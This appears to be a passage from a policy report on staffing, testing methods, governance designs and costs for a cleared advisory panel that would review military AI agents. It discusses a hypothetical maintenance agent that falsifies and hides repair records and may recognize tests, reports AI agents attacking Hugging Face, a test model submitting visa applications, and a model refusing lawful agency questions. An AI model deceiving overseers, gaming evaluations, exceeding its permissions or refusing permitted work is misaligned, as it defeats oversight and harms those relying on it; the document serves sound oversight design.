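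The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Suppose also that the air force uses the agent at every base, on 100,000 orders a day.

| Clean trials | Highest plausible failure rate | False records a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 54,000 | 1 in 18,000 | 5 or 6 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 |

The third row is there for scale, because OpenAI's tests of Astra included a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Few customers could run a test that large, and even a perfect score would not rule out several false records a day. If one trial produced a false record, testers would need more trials, about 474,000 in total, to support the same limit of one false record a day.

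The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If testers produce 300,000 orders by changing the aircraft numbers on 300 templates, they may learn little more than they would from 300 trials. A high count also doesn't help if the agent can recognize a test.

A second safeguard can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the agent produces no false records in 300 trials, which puts its rate of false records below 1 in 100, and the signature check stops all 3,000 attempts to get past it, which puts its miss rate below 1 in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, a false record gets through less than once in 100,000 orders. Showing this takes 3,300 trials instead of 300,000, at slightly lower confidence. But the saving disappears if the failures happen together, for example when a network outage disables the check and also causes the agent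 to produce false records. The panel should spend much of its time looking for such cases.

Real operations could supply the rest. At 100,000 orders a day, three days of service would provide 300,000 trials, if someone checked every one. For a while, the agent could propose closures while mechanics did the paperwork as before, and testers could compare the two. This would fit the plans of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) to use data from every stage of a system's life, including early operations. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) acknowledges that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and calls for constant checks of simulations against physical tests. Nobody can check simulations of wartime conditions this way until there is a war, so the panel should list those conditions as untested.

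If the panel finds no faults and can't name one its tests would have caught, the search has probably failed. Someone outside the testing team should plant a few faults and count how many the testers find.

### Stating confidence and setting an expiry date

The panel has to decide which conclusions to express as numbers. It can use the number of trials to put a limit on the failure rate, but it can't put a number on the chance that the agent recognized the tests. A ratio of margin to uncertainty, like the one the weapons laboratories use, would imply more precision than the evidence supports. For the maintenance agent, the panel might report that false records were rarer than 1 in 1,000 in peacetime trials, that it had only moderate confidence that this rate would hold when nobody was checking, and that it had no evidence about wartime. It should record any disagreement among its members.

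The summary should also state which findings would change the panel's advice, such as one order closed without a signature, or a difference between sampled and unsampled weeks. If the commander can't tell from the summary which new fact would reverse the advice, the panel should rewrite it. It would also be useful to include a statement like the one that opens METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, on whether OpenAI's redactions removed anything important to the conclusions.

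In an assessment that ended in mid-March 2026, METR's tester judged that models were still too incompetent to do meaningful damage. Four months later, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack differed from the scenario METR assessed, but an official who relied on the spring finding in August would have been badly misled.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that findings lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. They also recommend reviewing slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, responding to new releases and incidents as they happen, and monitoring the fastest-changing behavior continuously. A panel reviewing the maintenance agent could set its finding to expire after six months, or sooner if the company replaced the model, the base gave the agent a new password, or someone found a false record.

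Officials may still quote a review after it expires, especially if it is favorable. The commander can keep this from doing harm by ending the agent's authority to close repair orders on the day the review expires.

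## Finding cleared people who know frontier AI

A panel whose findings expire after six months has to repeat its reviews, and some of that work needs specialists who have recently trained or attacked frontier models. Few people have that experience, and many of them will not meet at least one of the panel's other requirements. They must be US citizens, pass a background investigation, accept much less money than they could earn elsewhere and have no stake in the product under review.

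### Why physicists were easier to recruit in 1960

JASON's founders could find cleared experts much more easily. A large share of American physicists had worked on the atomic bomb and radar during the Second World War, and a clearance had become an ordinary part of a physicist's career. After the war, many returned to universities and kept consulting for the weapons laboratories. Their universities paid them for the academic year and left their summers free.

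The government also held the most interesting secrets. A theorist who wanted to know how a thermonuclear weapon worked had to get a clearance. In AI, specialists most want to know how a few companies train their models, what went wrong along the way, and what the unreleased versions can do, and the companies hold those secrets. A clearance gives access to none of this, though it does give access to military logs, which will attract some researchers but probably not most.

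Professors can still study models whose makers publish the weights, and outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research have found serious faults in company models. But both need a company's permission to examine its newest systems.

### Citizenship

An executive order limits security clearances to US citizens, according to ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens*. An agency can give a foreigner with rare and urgently needed skills a "limited access authorization", but only up to Secret, and the agency generally has to show that no cleared person could do the work.

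The best figures on who this excludes come from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which traced more than 10,000 authors of papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 34 percent worked in the United States. Only 13 percent had earned their first degree there, and 89 percent of that group had stayed. Those who stayed made up about 11.6 percent of all the authors, or a third of those working in the country. The other two-thirds had earned their first degree abroad, many of them in China.

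The country where a researcher earned a first degree is a rough guide to citizenship. Some who studied abroad have since become US citizens, and some who studied in the United States never did. The share who could apply for a clearance may be well above a third. Even at a third, the sample would contain about 1,200 eligible people, and it covers only 40 percent of the conference's authors. A panel that needs ten specialists will have enough citizens to choose from, but it may struggle to find ten who have worked on a frontier model, want to advise a military and are free for the summer.

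There are few figures on the AI companies' own staff. The Economist found that 15 percent of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 held at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those who have become US citizens can apply for a clearance, but investigators will ask about foreign contacts and travel, and an applicant with parents in Beijing may wait longer or be turned down.

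A panel can still use people it can't clear. These people could design tests on an unclassified network, using invented aircraft and parts, and cleared members could then run the tests on the secret network. JASON's 2016 AI study relied on unclassified briefings, so this wouldn't be a big change. But the uncleared designers wouldn't learn which tests had worked unless security officers agreed to tell them.

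### Eight months for a clearance

ClearanceJobs reports that a contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance, with 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 for an official to decide. An applicant for a summer session that begins on July 1 would have to submit the forms by the previous October 31, and many cases take longer than average. In that time, the air base's contractor might have replaced the model behind its maintenance agent twice.

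Official figures can look better because until recently they covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases. By that measure, the investigation alone fell from 157 days to 60, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust* reports that the whole process still took 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114. The backlog of investigations has also grown, from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, June 2026) describes the agency's hopes for automation, but faster checks won't help much if the official's decision remains the longest stage.

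About 80 percent of the government's new workers start after a preliminary decision, while the full investigation continues. That estimate comes from incomplete agency data and includes people who never see classified information. A preliminary decision may be enough for someone to work on a test design, but probably not to read a weapon's logs.

Moving a cleared person to another post within the Pentagon takes about two days. A new panel should therefore begin with people who already hold clearances, including Jasons, and start clearing AI specialists long before it has a study for them. Those applications need a sponsor who can show a need for access.

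A panel that wanted to be its own contractor would also need a clearance to handle secrets, and an organization can't nominate itself for one, as National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains. A government office or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a specific piece of classified work. Under the industrial security rule on eCFR, the government may also require anyone who can influence how the organization performs that work to hold a clearance, or let the organization formally exclude them. A steering committee member who was excluded would have little influence over that work. Using an existing host such as MITRE avoids most of these problems.

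### Pay, shares and secrecy

JASON members earned $850 a day in 2004, which is roughly $1,500 in today's money. Six weeks at that rate comes to about $45,000. AI companies pay much more. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, although people at Meta disputed how common such offers were.

Shares probably matter to more researchers than bonuses do. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq at $83 a share on November 19, 2026, and closed that day at $97.17, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. An employee with 10,000 shares would have gained about $142,000 that day, more than three summers' pay on the panel.

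The panel can't match this. Doubling the daily rate for ten specialists would add about $450,000 a year, which is modest next to the $7 million cost of administering JASON, but it would mainly help people at universities and nonprofits. Researchers who have already made their money may be easier to attract. A big stock listing could produce quite a few of them once they are free to sell their shares.

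Selling would also remove a conflict of interest. Federal ethics rules have long let a government employee work on a matter involving a listed company if he owns no more than $15,000 of its shares. At Anthropic's first closing price, that is 154 shares. The rule applies to members of appointed boards who count as government employees, but not to contractors such as the Jasons, so a self-selected panel would have to adopt its own limit. It would also need a rule on salaries, since an employee of a company that sells to the Pentagon has a stake in the panel's conclusions even if he owns no shares.

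Secrecy can also put researchers at a professional disadvantage. People with access to intelligence material agree to submit related writing for review before publication. AI researchers often publish within weeks, so a two-month delay can let someone else publish first. Company employees would need their employer's permission as well.

A specialist might learn from a secret log how the maintenance agent hid its false repair records, and be unable to tell the colleagues building the next version. Some specialists will also work with people who object to any military project. In 1972, protesters picketed the homes of JASON members, and a young researcher without tenure has more to lose than those professors did.

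### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A specialist's employer can also fall out with the sponsor. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The company signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for "all lawful use cases," but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that attack without human intervention.

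Negotiations failed, and in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a term officials normally reserve for foreign adversaries. He issued formal decisions under two laws on March 3, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down the decision made under a military purchasing law, which deals with the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. The judge also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other decision, which rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law covers interference by "any person", and the majority held that the government didn't have to show bad intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic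 From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority saw no connection between the decision and Anthropic's public statements, and attributed it to the company's refusal of a contract term.

The appeals court relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. However, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

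Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, with support from 17 former national security officials. The government opposed the request on November 18. As of November 20, the court hadn't decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely.

The designation applies to Anthropic's products and services, not to its employees, but it could still keep them off a panel. A researcher who was cleared to support Claude on secret networks would no longer need access when that work ended. The Pentagon has also asked contractors to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products, so lawyers for the panel's host might advise against inviting Anthropic's staff. The panel would probably also lose the use of Claude to read logs, which matters if it wants to check one company's model with another's.

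Employees of other companies would also have reason to be careful. The former officials argue that the government punished Anthropic as a warning to other contractors and AI companies. The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation and the San Francisco judge accepted it, so a researcher at another company can't be sure which kind of disagreement would hurt her employer, and she may decide it's safer to say little.

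Yet a cleared panel could have helped with part of the dispute. Within weeks, its scientists could have tested how often the model refuses a lawful military task and how quickly an operator can get the work done another way. They couldn't have settled whether the Pentagon should have the two uses Anthropic refused, but both sides would have known more about the risk they were arguing over.

A panel can reduce the risk of losing members to an employer's contract dispute by appointing them as individuals. It could also arrange some clearances through the Energy Department, which isn't bound by a Pentagon purchasing order. A defense secretary could still refuse to share information with those members.

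### Schemes that have tried to find people

The Defense Science Study Group introduces young science and engineering professors to military problems over two years of briefings and visits to bases. IDA, JASON's first manager, runs it for DARPA. Each class has fewer than 20 professors, and the program has trained a few hundred people since the mid-1980s, some of whom have gone on to advise the government. It is a good model for building a pool of cleared people in advance. But it is slow, and it teaches professors about defense, while a panel on AI also needs people who have worked on frontier models.

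In June 2025 the Army took a faster route and made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Three worked for Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, and the fourth, Bob McGrew, had been OpenAI's research chief. They know the industry well, but as part-time officers they answer to the Army, and Palantir is one of its major suppliers. They can advise a general on what to buy, but they can't independently judge whether a competitor's system is safe.

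Companies have also recruited former officials. In August 2025, Anthropic set up an advisory council of former senators and former senior defense and intelligence officials. Its members understand how the Pentagon works, but they advise the company rather than the military, and most have no experience training models. The council didn't prevent Anthropic's break with the Pentagon six months later, though no council could have guaranteed that.

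Government AI institutes have done better at attracting specialists. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the institute has since found faults that a company's own tests missed. The institute hired him permanently rather than borrowing him from a company. American law lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, with a possible extension, and the Pentagon has a separate exchange program for company employees. An employee who will return to a company in a year can hardly judge its products impartially, so borrowed staff are better suited to designing tests than to conducting the final review.

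Many people are interested in public service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) reports 3,700 applicants for one fellowship in AI safety policy. Those applicants wanted to work on policy, and the figure doesn't show how many could get a clearance or had trained a large model. But a panel that advertised openly might find good people its members had never met, which would also help address the complaint that JASON is a narrow club.

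Secure rooms near the companies would make attendance easier. Most of the leading American AI companies are in or near San Francisco, and a researcher who could read secret files across town might give the panel one day a week instead of six weeks in La Jolla. Each room would need a cleared host and a sponsor, and it wouldn't shorten the eight-month wait. Members would also lose some of the long in-person arguments that the Jasons value.

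### A model panel of 30

Suppose a new panel has 30 members, about the size of JASON in its smaller years, and a third of them are AI specialists. The numbers below are illustrative, and the two-year limits are a judgment.

| Members | Number | What they must stay out of |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists, statisticians and engineers from universities | 12 | Studies of companies that pay them, fund their laboratories or have sold them shares |
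| Computer security experts | 4 | Systems they helped to build or defend |
| Auditors, fraud investigators and psychologists | 4 | Clients of the past two years |
| AI specialists at universities and nonprofits | 3 | Companies that give them money or free computing |
| AI specialists who have left a company | 3 | Their old employer for two years, and any company whose shares they still hold |
| AI specialists who work for a company | 4 | Their employer's systems, its competitors' systems and advice on which product to buy |

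Suppose the panel reviews the air base's maintenance agent, which runs on a model from company A. The four company employees work for A, B, C and D. A's employee can't judge her own employer. The other three can't judge a competitor, and company A wouldn't show them its training records anyway. One of the three former employees left A last year, and one of the three specialists from universities and nonprofits uses computing credits from A. That leaves four of the ten specialists. If a review like this needs three, the panel can do only one at a time.

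The company employees could still teach the other members how current models behave and help design methods for detecting whether a model recognizes a test, then leave before the panel opens A's records. Giving their four seats to people who have left the industry would reduce the conflicts of interest, but a former employee who waits two years to review her old company will by then know much less about how it trains its models.

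If the Pentagon quarreled with company B, the panel might lose B's employee. That wouldn't affect the review of company A's model, because she had already stepped aside from it. But if officials also objected to a former employee of B, only three of the four available specialists would remain, and the review would stop if one of them fell ill.

Recruiting the ten specialists could take about 50 invitations, if half of the people invited are citizens, half of those citizens are willing, and four in five of the willing get a clearance in time. To run two such reviews at once, the panel would need about 20 specialists and 100 invitations, which would leave only ten seats for the people who check the specialists' work.

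## Designs for a cleared advisory body on AI alignment

A panel of 30 would share part of its subject with a Pentagon committee on advanced AI, a White House task force, and a small testing center in the Commerce Department. None of them is a group of outside scientists who choose their own colleagues. Others have proposed a much larger testing center and a board with the power to stop an AI project.

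### The Pentagon's steering committee

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 required the defense secretary to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair it. Other seats go to the second-ranking officer of each armed service, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can also choose members from "innovation centers", which might include professors or company employees.

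The committee has to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach artificial general intelligence (AGI). It must forecast where the technology is going, study what rival countries may do with it, and plan how people will be able to override it. The override requirement is the closest the law comes to addressing loss of control. The committee meets at least every three months and must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report. The committee's legal authority ends on December 31, 2027.

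These officials can change what the department buys, which no outside panel can do. But they also run the programs they would have to question, and the law gives them wide discretion. Lawfare, a legal publication, pointed out that the law doesn't define AGI, so the committee could choose a definition that no system will meet for years.

Other staff check the systems already in use. The same act set up a team under the chief digital and AI officer to assess the department's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). The department has had trouble staffing this kind of work. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a Government Accountability Office finding that the office responsible since 2022 for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February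 2026.

Congress may add to this in the act for fiscal year 2027, which it still had to negotiate and pass in mid-November (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee published text for a Pentagon program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A separate bipartisan Senate bill would require more reporting on the commercial models the military uses and give large AI contractors voluntary guidance (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

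*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026), which a North Carolina congressman filed in June, is the most ambitious proposal. It would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. At least half of its technical staff would need graduate training or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and the department would have to write hiring standards that cover alignment research. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time in AI companies to keep their knowledge current. These placements would help with the shortage of specialists, but they could create the same conflicts of interest as borrowing company staff. The amendment would not change the steering committee.

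### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," named with his preferred term for AI. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, is one of three vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice takes part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

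The group adopted its charter on October 15 and must report to Trump within 120 days, by February 12, 2027, on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. At the same meeting, it asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a risk study (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The president appoints the council's advisers from outside the government. Their study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", which is the part closest to alignment.

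The choice of leader for the study is a weakness. Clayton told CNBC that David Sacks would lead it, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks is a technology investor who used to be Trump's AI adviser, so he will be assessing the results of a policy he helped to make. However, he knows the companies and has the president's attention, advantages that more detached scientists would often lack.

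The task force has also started to deal with incidents, the first involving an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders warned companies that they wouldn't tolerate "delayed notification", but the first meeting didn't discuss new laws or rules. Michael is in charge of designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. By law he also sits on the Pentagon's steering committee, and he directs the study topics of the department's merged science and innovation board. If he misjudged a company's warning, the people best placed to notice would be working under or alongside him.

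Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the task force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. She had a point about its lifespan, since the charter established the group for only 120 days. A charter that short would expire before a panel reviewing a model every six months could do its first repeat review.

### A larger testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests frontier models, some of them in classified settings. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a policy fellow's 2025 paper for the Federation of American Scientists, proposes turning it into a much bigger organization called CAISI+. CAISI+ would stay in the Commerce Department, evaluate dangerous capabilities and deceptive behavior, fund alignment research and advise the president in emergencies.

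The plan would give the center 80 to 150 technical staff, $155 million to $275 million for setup and $67 million to $155 million a year after that. Some tests require a model's weights, and anyone who stole them could run the model, so the plan includes a secure building cut off from outside networks. The building would hold 128 to 512 advanced processors, far fewer than the many thousands that companies use for training.

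The director would by law be the president's main adviser on AI risks, with authority to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and to call emergency meetings of the National Security Council's senior committees. Few scientific advisers have had that kind of access. The plan leaves open whether the center should be able to demand documents or access to models, and asks the White House to study the question.

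Government has since moved the other way. In November the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the center, whose new name includes the words "Super Intelligence", had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. It still gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and the next resigned after a few months. Two anonymous former officials described a request that the center's staff report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the center influence and money, but critics worry that officials will soften its findings.

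The center's advantage for a military customer is that it belongs to another department, so its staff have no Pentagon program to defend. The plan would also protect the work with a five-year authorization, an audit in the third year and a National Academies review of its science. But a president could still dismiss the director, and will want to choose the director carefully because the director can call an emergency meeting of the security council.

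### A board that can stop the work

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) drew on interviews with specialists to propose ways to make AGI development less dangerous if the US government took it over and ran it as a single project. She took no position on whether the government should do so. One of her proposals is a board of technical experts that Congress would authorize to approve or reject the most important decisions, especially whether to train a new model or give an existing one wider permissions.

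Before each new stage, the project would have to present a safety case, so the burden of proof would fall on the builders. The technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing used in training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on an agreed list. The reporting thresholds would be well below those for a pause, to give the board time to think. Staff could raise objections through a protected channel, and someone else could speak for those who wanted to stay anonymous.

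For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggested copying CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent intelligence to the president since 1959. In its first year, it cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. CRITIC is worth copying even without a board. When hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, a nine-hour delay in warning somebody who could act would have let the attack continue.

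The government has no publicly known central AGI project. Harrigan's amendment would have the Pentagon study whether to start one, along with its chain of command, size and security, but it doesn't mention a board of this kind.

### Two ways to use the JASON model

Congress could order a study from JASON itself. It has done this for nuclear weapons, and the 2019 law that restored JASON's contract would support doing it for AI. A good first study would stick to questions that generalists can answer, such as whether the air base's maintenance agent can reach the supply system or keep running after someone switches it off. At the 2021 contract's prices, a small study would cost about $730,000, including its share of the overhead. The law ordering it should name an agency to pay, require the developer to provide its test records as a condition of the military's next purchase, and set a date for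 a public summary.

Using JASON would be quick, but it depends on a contract that was due to stop taking new orders in August 2026. JASON would also need specialists it may not have. Congress could ask it to review the evidence behind the steering committee's January report, which will already have an unclassified version. The timing is good because Democrats will take over both chambers in January and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon.

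The alternative is a new panel that chooses its own members. If officials picked the first members, however, they would be creating an appointed board. JASON avoided this because five physicists agreed to start it themselves. Congress could ask the National Academies to name the first eight members after public comment, and those eight would then choose the other 22. After that, the Pentagon would have no say in membership, and the Academies could not remove anyone. The Academies might choose eight eminent people who all know one another, so the law should require at least two of the eight to have recent experience training or attacking frontier models.

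### Five tests

The table compares the six designs by who controls them and what they may do. For the board, some answers would depend on the law that created it. The last row describes a panel built on the terms that JASON's history suggests.

| Design | Who picks members | Who pays | Who sets the question | What members may see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | Congress, mostly by naming offices; the secretary adds others | The Pentagon | Congress | Whatever the department holds | An unclassified report, which the deputy secretary must release |
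| Science council's risk study | The president | The executive branch | The White House task force | What agencies and companies provide | What the White House releases |
| Larger testing center | The government hires staff and appoints the director | Congress, through the Commerce Department | Congress, in a broad mandate | Company models, sometimes with their weights | Yearly reports to Congress |
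| Binding board | Depends on the law | Congress, with the project | The builders, each time they need approval | Regular reports from the technical teams | Depends on the law |
| JASON study ordered by Congress | JASON's steering committee | The agency that Congress names | Congress and the agency, with JASON's help | What the agency provides | What the agency releases, unless the law requires a summary |
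| New self-selecting panel | The Academies name eight, who choose the rest | Two departments, under separate contracts | Sponsors or Congress; the panel may refuse | Models, logs and staff that purchase contracts guarantee | Its own summary, after a security review |

The steering committee is the least independent body here, but it has a clearer duty to publish than JASON because Congress wrote that duty into the law. Without such a clause, officials tend to withhold documents even when they would gain from releasing them. In August the administration told a few companies that it wouldn't publish its new framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Some people in the industry worried that other companies wouldn't volunteer for a review they knew nothing about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

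The designs also differ in which records each body could see. Members of the steering committee can see any military log they ask for but have no right to a company's training records. The testing center has the opposite problem, because it deals with companies and would need the Pentagon's permission to read logs from the air base. Somebody has to see both the logs and the training records to find out why the maintenance agent falsified its records. The board would come closest, since one project would hold all of them, but it only works if the government builds the models itself.

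A self-selecting panel is the best design for membership, but its access to systems is weak unless the military writes an access clause into every purchase contract. With so many contracts, officials will leave the clause out of some, by mistake or because the company objected. A sensible rule would be for the panel to report any system bought without the clause as unreviewed.

### The case against binding power

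The best argument against letting advisers stop a program is that they would lose their independence, though advisers whose sponsors have ignored them often wish for that power. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer of the United States, whom only the president, the courts or the head of a department can appoint. A panel with a veto could therefore not choose its own members. The Court has since limited Congress's ability to protect such officers from dismissal. Three defense secretaries in five years have cleared out boards that could only give advice, and a secretary would have even more reason to clear out a board that could block a weapon.

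A veto would also make officials less candid with the members. Officials take doubtful ideas to JASON because the answer is discreet and the decision remains theirs. A program manager who knew that the panel could end his program would send a lawyer with the engineers and answer only the questions the members asked. The members would have to be more careful too. They can currently tell a sponsor that a system will probably fail, but they might hesitate to veto it without being more certain.

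A panel that could block systems would also make it unclear who answers for mistakes. If it blocked a system that would have protected a base and people died there, the commander would have to explain a decision she didn't make. On AI, the panel would often be deciding without the facts, so a cautious panel would block everything and a confident one would approve systems it didn't understand.

Supporters of binding power can reply that advice is enough only when a sponsor who ignores it can later correct the mistake. Officials who ignored JASON on the bombing of North Vietnam and on carbon dioxide suffered serious consequences, or left others to suffer them, but they could still change course. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that losing control of systems more powerful than people would be irreversible and probably catastrophic, so a project might not be able to learn by trial and error. Her board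 would also vote on only a few large decisions, and a commander under attack wouldn't have to wait for it.

They can also point out that other experts hold vetoes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members are presidential appointees with fixed terms, can refuse to license a reactor, which shows that a technical veto can work in peacetime. But President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025, which supports the advisers' worry.

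The supporters have the better argument for a central AGI project, where there would be few decisions and one mistake could be permanent. Presidents could pressure even an appointed board, but they would at least have to do so in the open. For the hundreds of ordinary systems that an armed service buys, the advisers' argument is stronger, because mistakes are usually reversible and the panel needs people to talk freely.

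For those systems, Congress could set the consequences of the panel's findings in law, so that the panel would only measure and report. The law might bar an AI agent from releasing aircraft on its own unless a review in the past six months had found its agreed limits intact. The defense secretary could waive this requirement in writing, with reasons, and would have to send the waiver to the defense committees within seven days. Waivers would probably become routine after a year or two, as exceptions tend to, but the committees could still track how many were issued.

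### What a new panel would cost

The figures below are illustrative, and the unit costs are assumed. Suppose the panel has 30 members, ten of them AI specialists, who meet for six weeks in summer and two in winter. Twelve permanent engineers rerun the tests whenever a company changes its model. The panel has 128 processors, the lowest number in the Federation of American Scientists' plan, and keeps them in a secure building that an Energy Department laboratory already runs.

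| Item | Assumption | New panel, per year | JASON, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' work | 40 days each, at $1,500 a day, or $3,000 for AI specialists | $2.4 million | Roughly $2 million to $3 million for all studies |
| Administration | Meetings, travel, clearances and secure offices for 30 people | $5.0 million | $6 million to $7 million for about 70 people |
| Permanent testing staff | 12 engineers at $400,000 each, including benefits and office costs | $4.8 million | None |
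| Computing | 128 processors at $50,000 each, replaced every four years, and the same again for power, security and upkeep | $3.2 million | Not among its contractor's listed duties |
| Total | | $15.4 million | About $9 million |

Without the engineers and computers needed for testing, the panel would cost $7.4 million, a little less than JASON costs. Testing doubles the cost. A sponsor might drop it and rely on the company's results, but the panel could then offer only limited assurance.

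Computing time would limit the testing less than writing the repair orders would. Ruling out a rate above one false record in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials with no failures. If 128 processors can run 200 copies of the maintenance agent at once and each repair order takes five minutes, those trials would take just over five days. Having a second model read all the logs might double that. The engineers would need much longer to write 300,000 repair orders that really differ from one another.

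The staff costs are the least certain assumption. Dividing the larger testing center's budget by the number of its technical staff gives $840,000 to just over $1 million per person, including computing and all other costs. At that rate, the new panel's engineers and computers would cost $10 million to $12 million instead of $8 million, and the total would be $17 million to $20 million. If no laboratory had room in a secure building, the panel couldn't afford to build one. It would have to test models at the companies or on the military's own copies, and would probably never hold a company's weights.

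Even at $20 million a year, the panel would cost less than a third of the larger center's lowest yearly budget, but it would do far less. With ten specialists it can manage about one deep review at a time, so a year's budget would cover a thorough review of one widely used system in the summer, a repeat in the winter and a few narrower studies that generalists can do alone. That is worth the money for an agent that closes 100,000 repair orders a day at every air base. For a scheduling program in one office, the commander should ask the testing center or do without the program.

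A reserve to cover one summer without the main sponsor would add about $3.9 million, a quarter of a year's budget. The managing organization would need to hold it so that the departing sponsor couldn't take it back. Government contracts rarely allow contractors to hold unspent money, so Congress would have to permit it in the law establishing the panel, or a foundation would have to supply the money and have no say in the studies it paid for.
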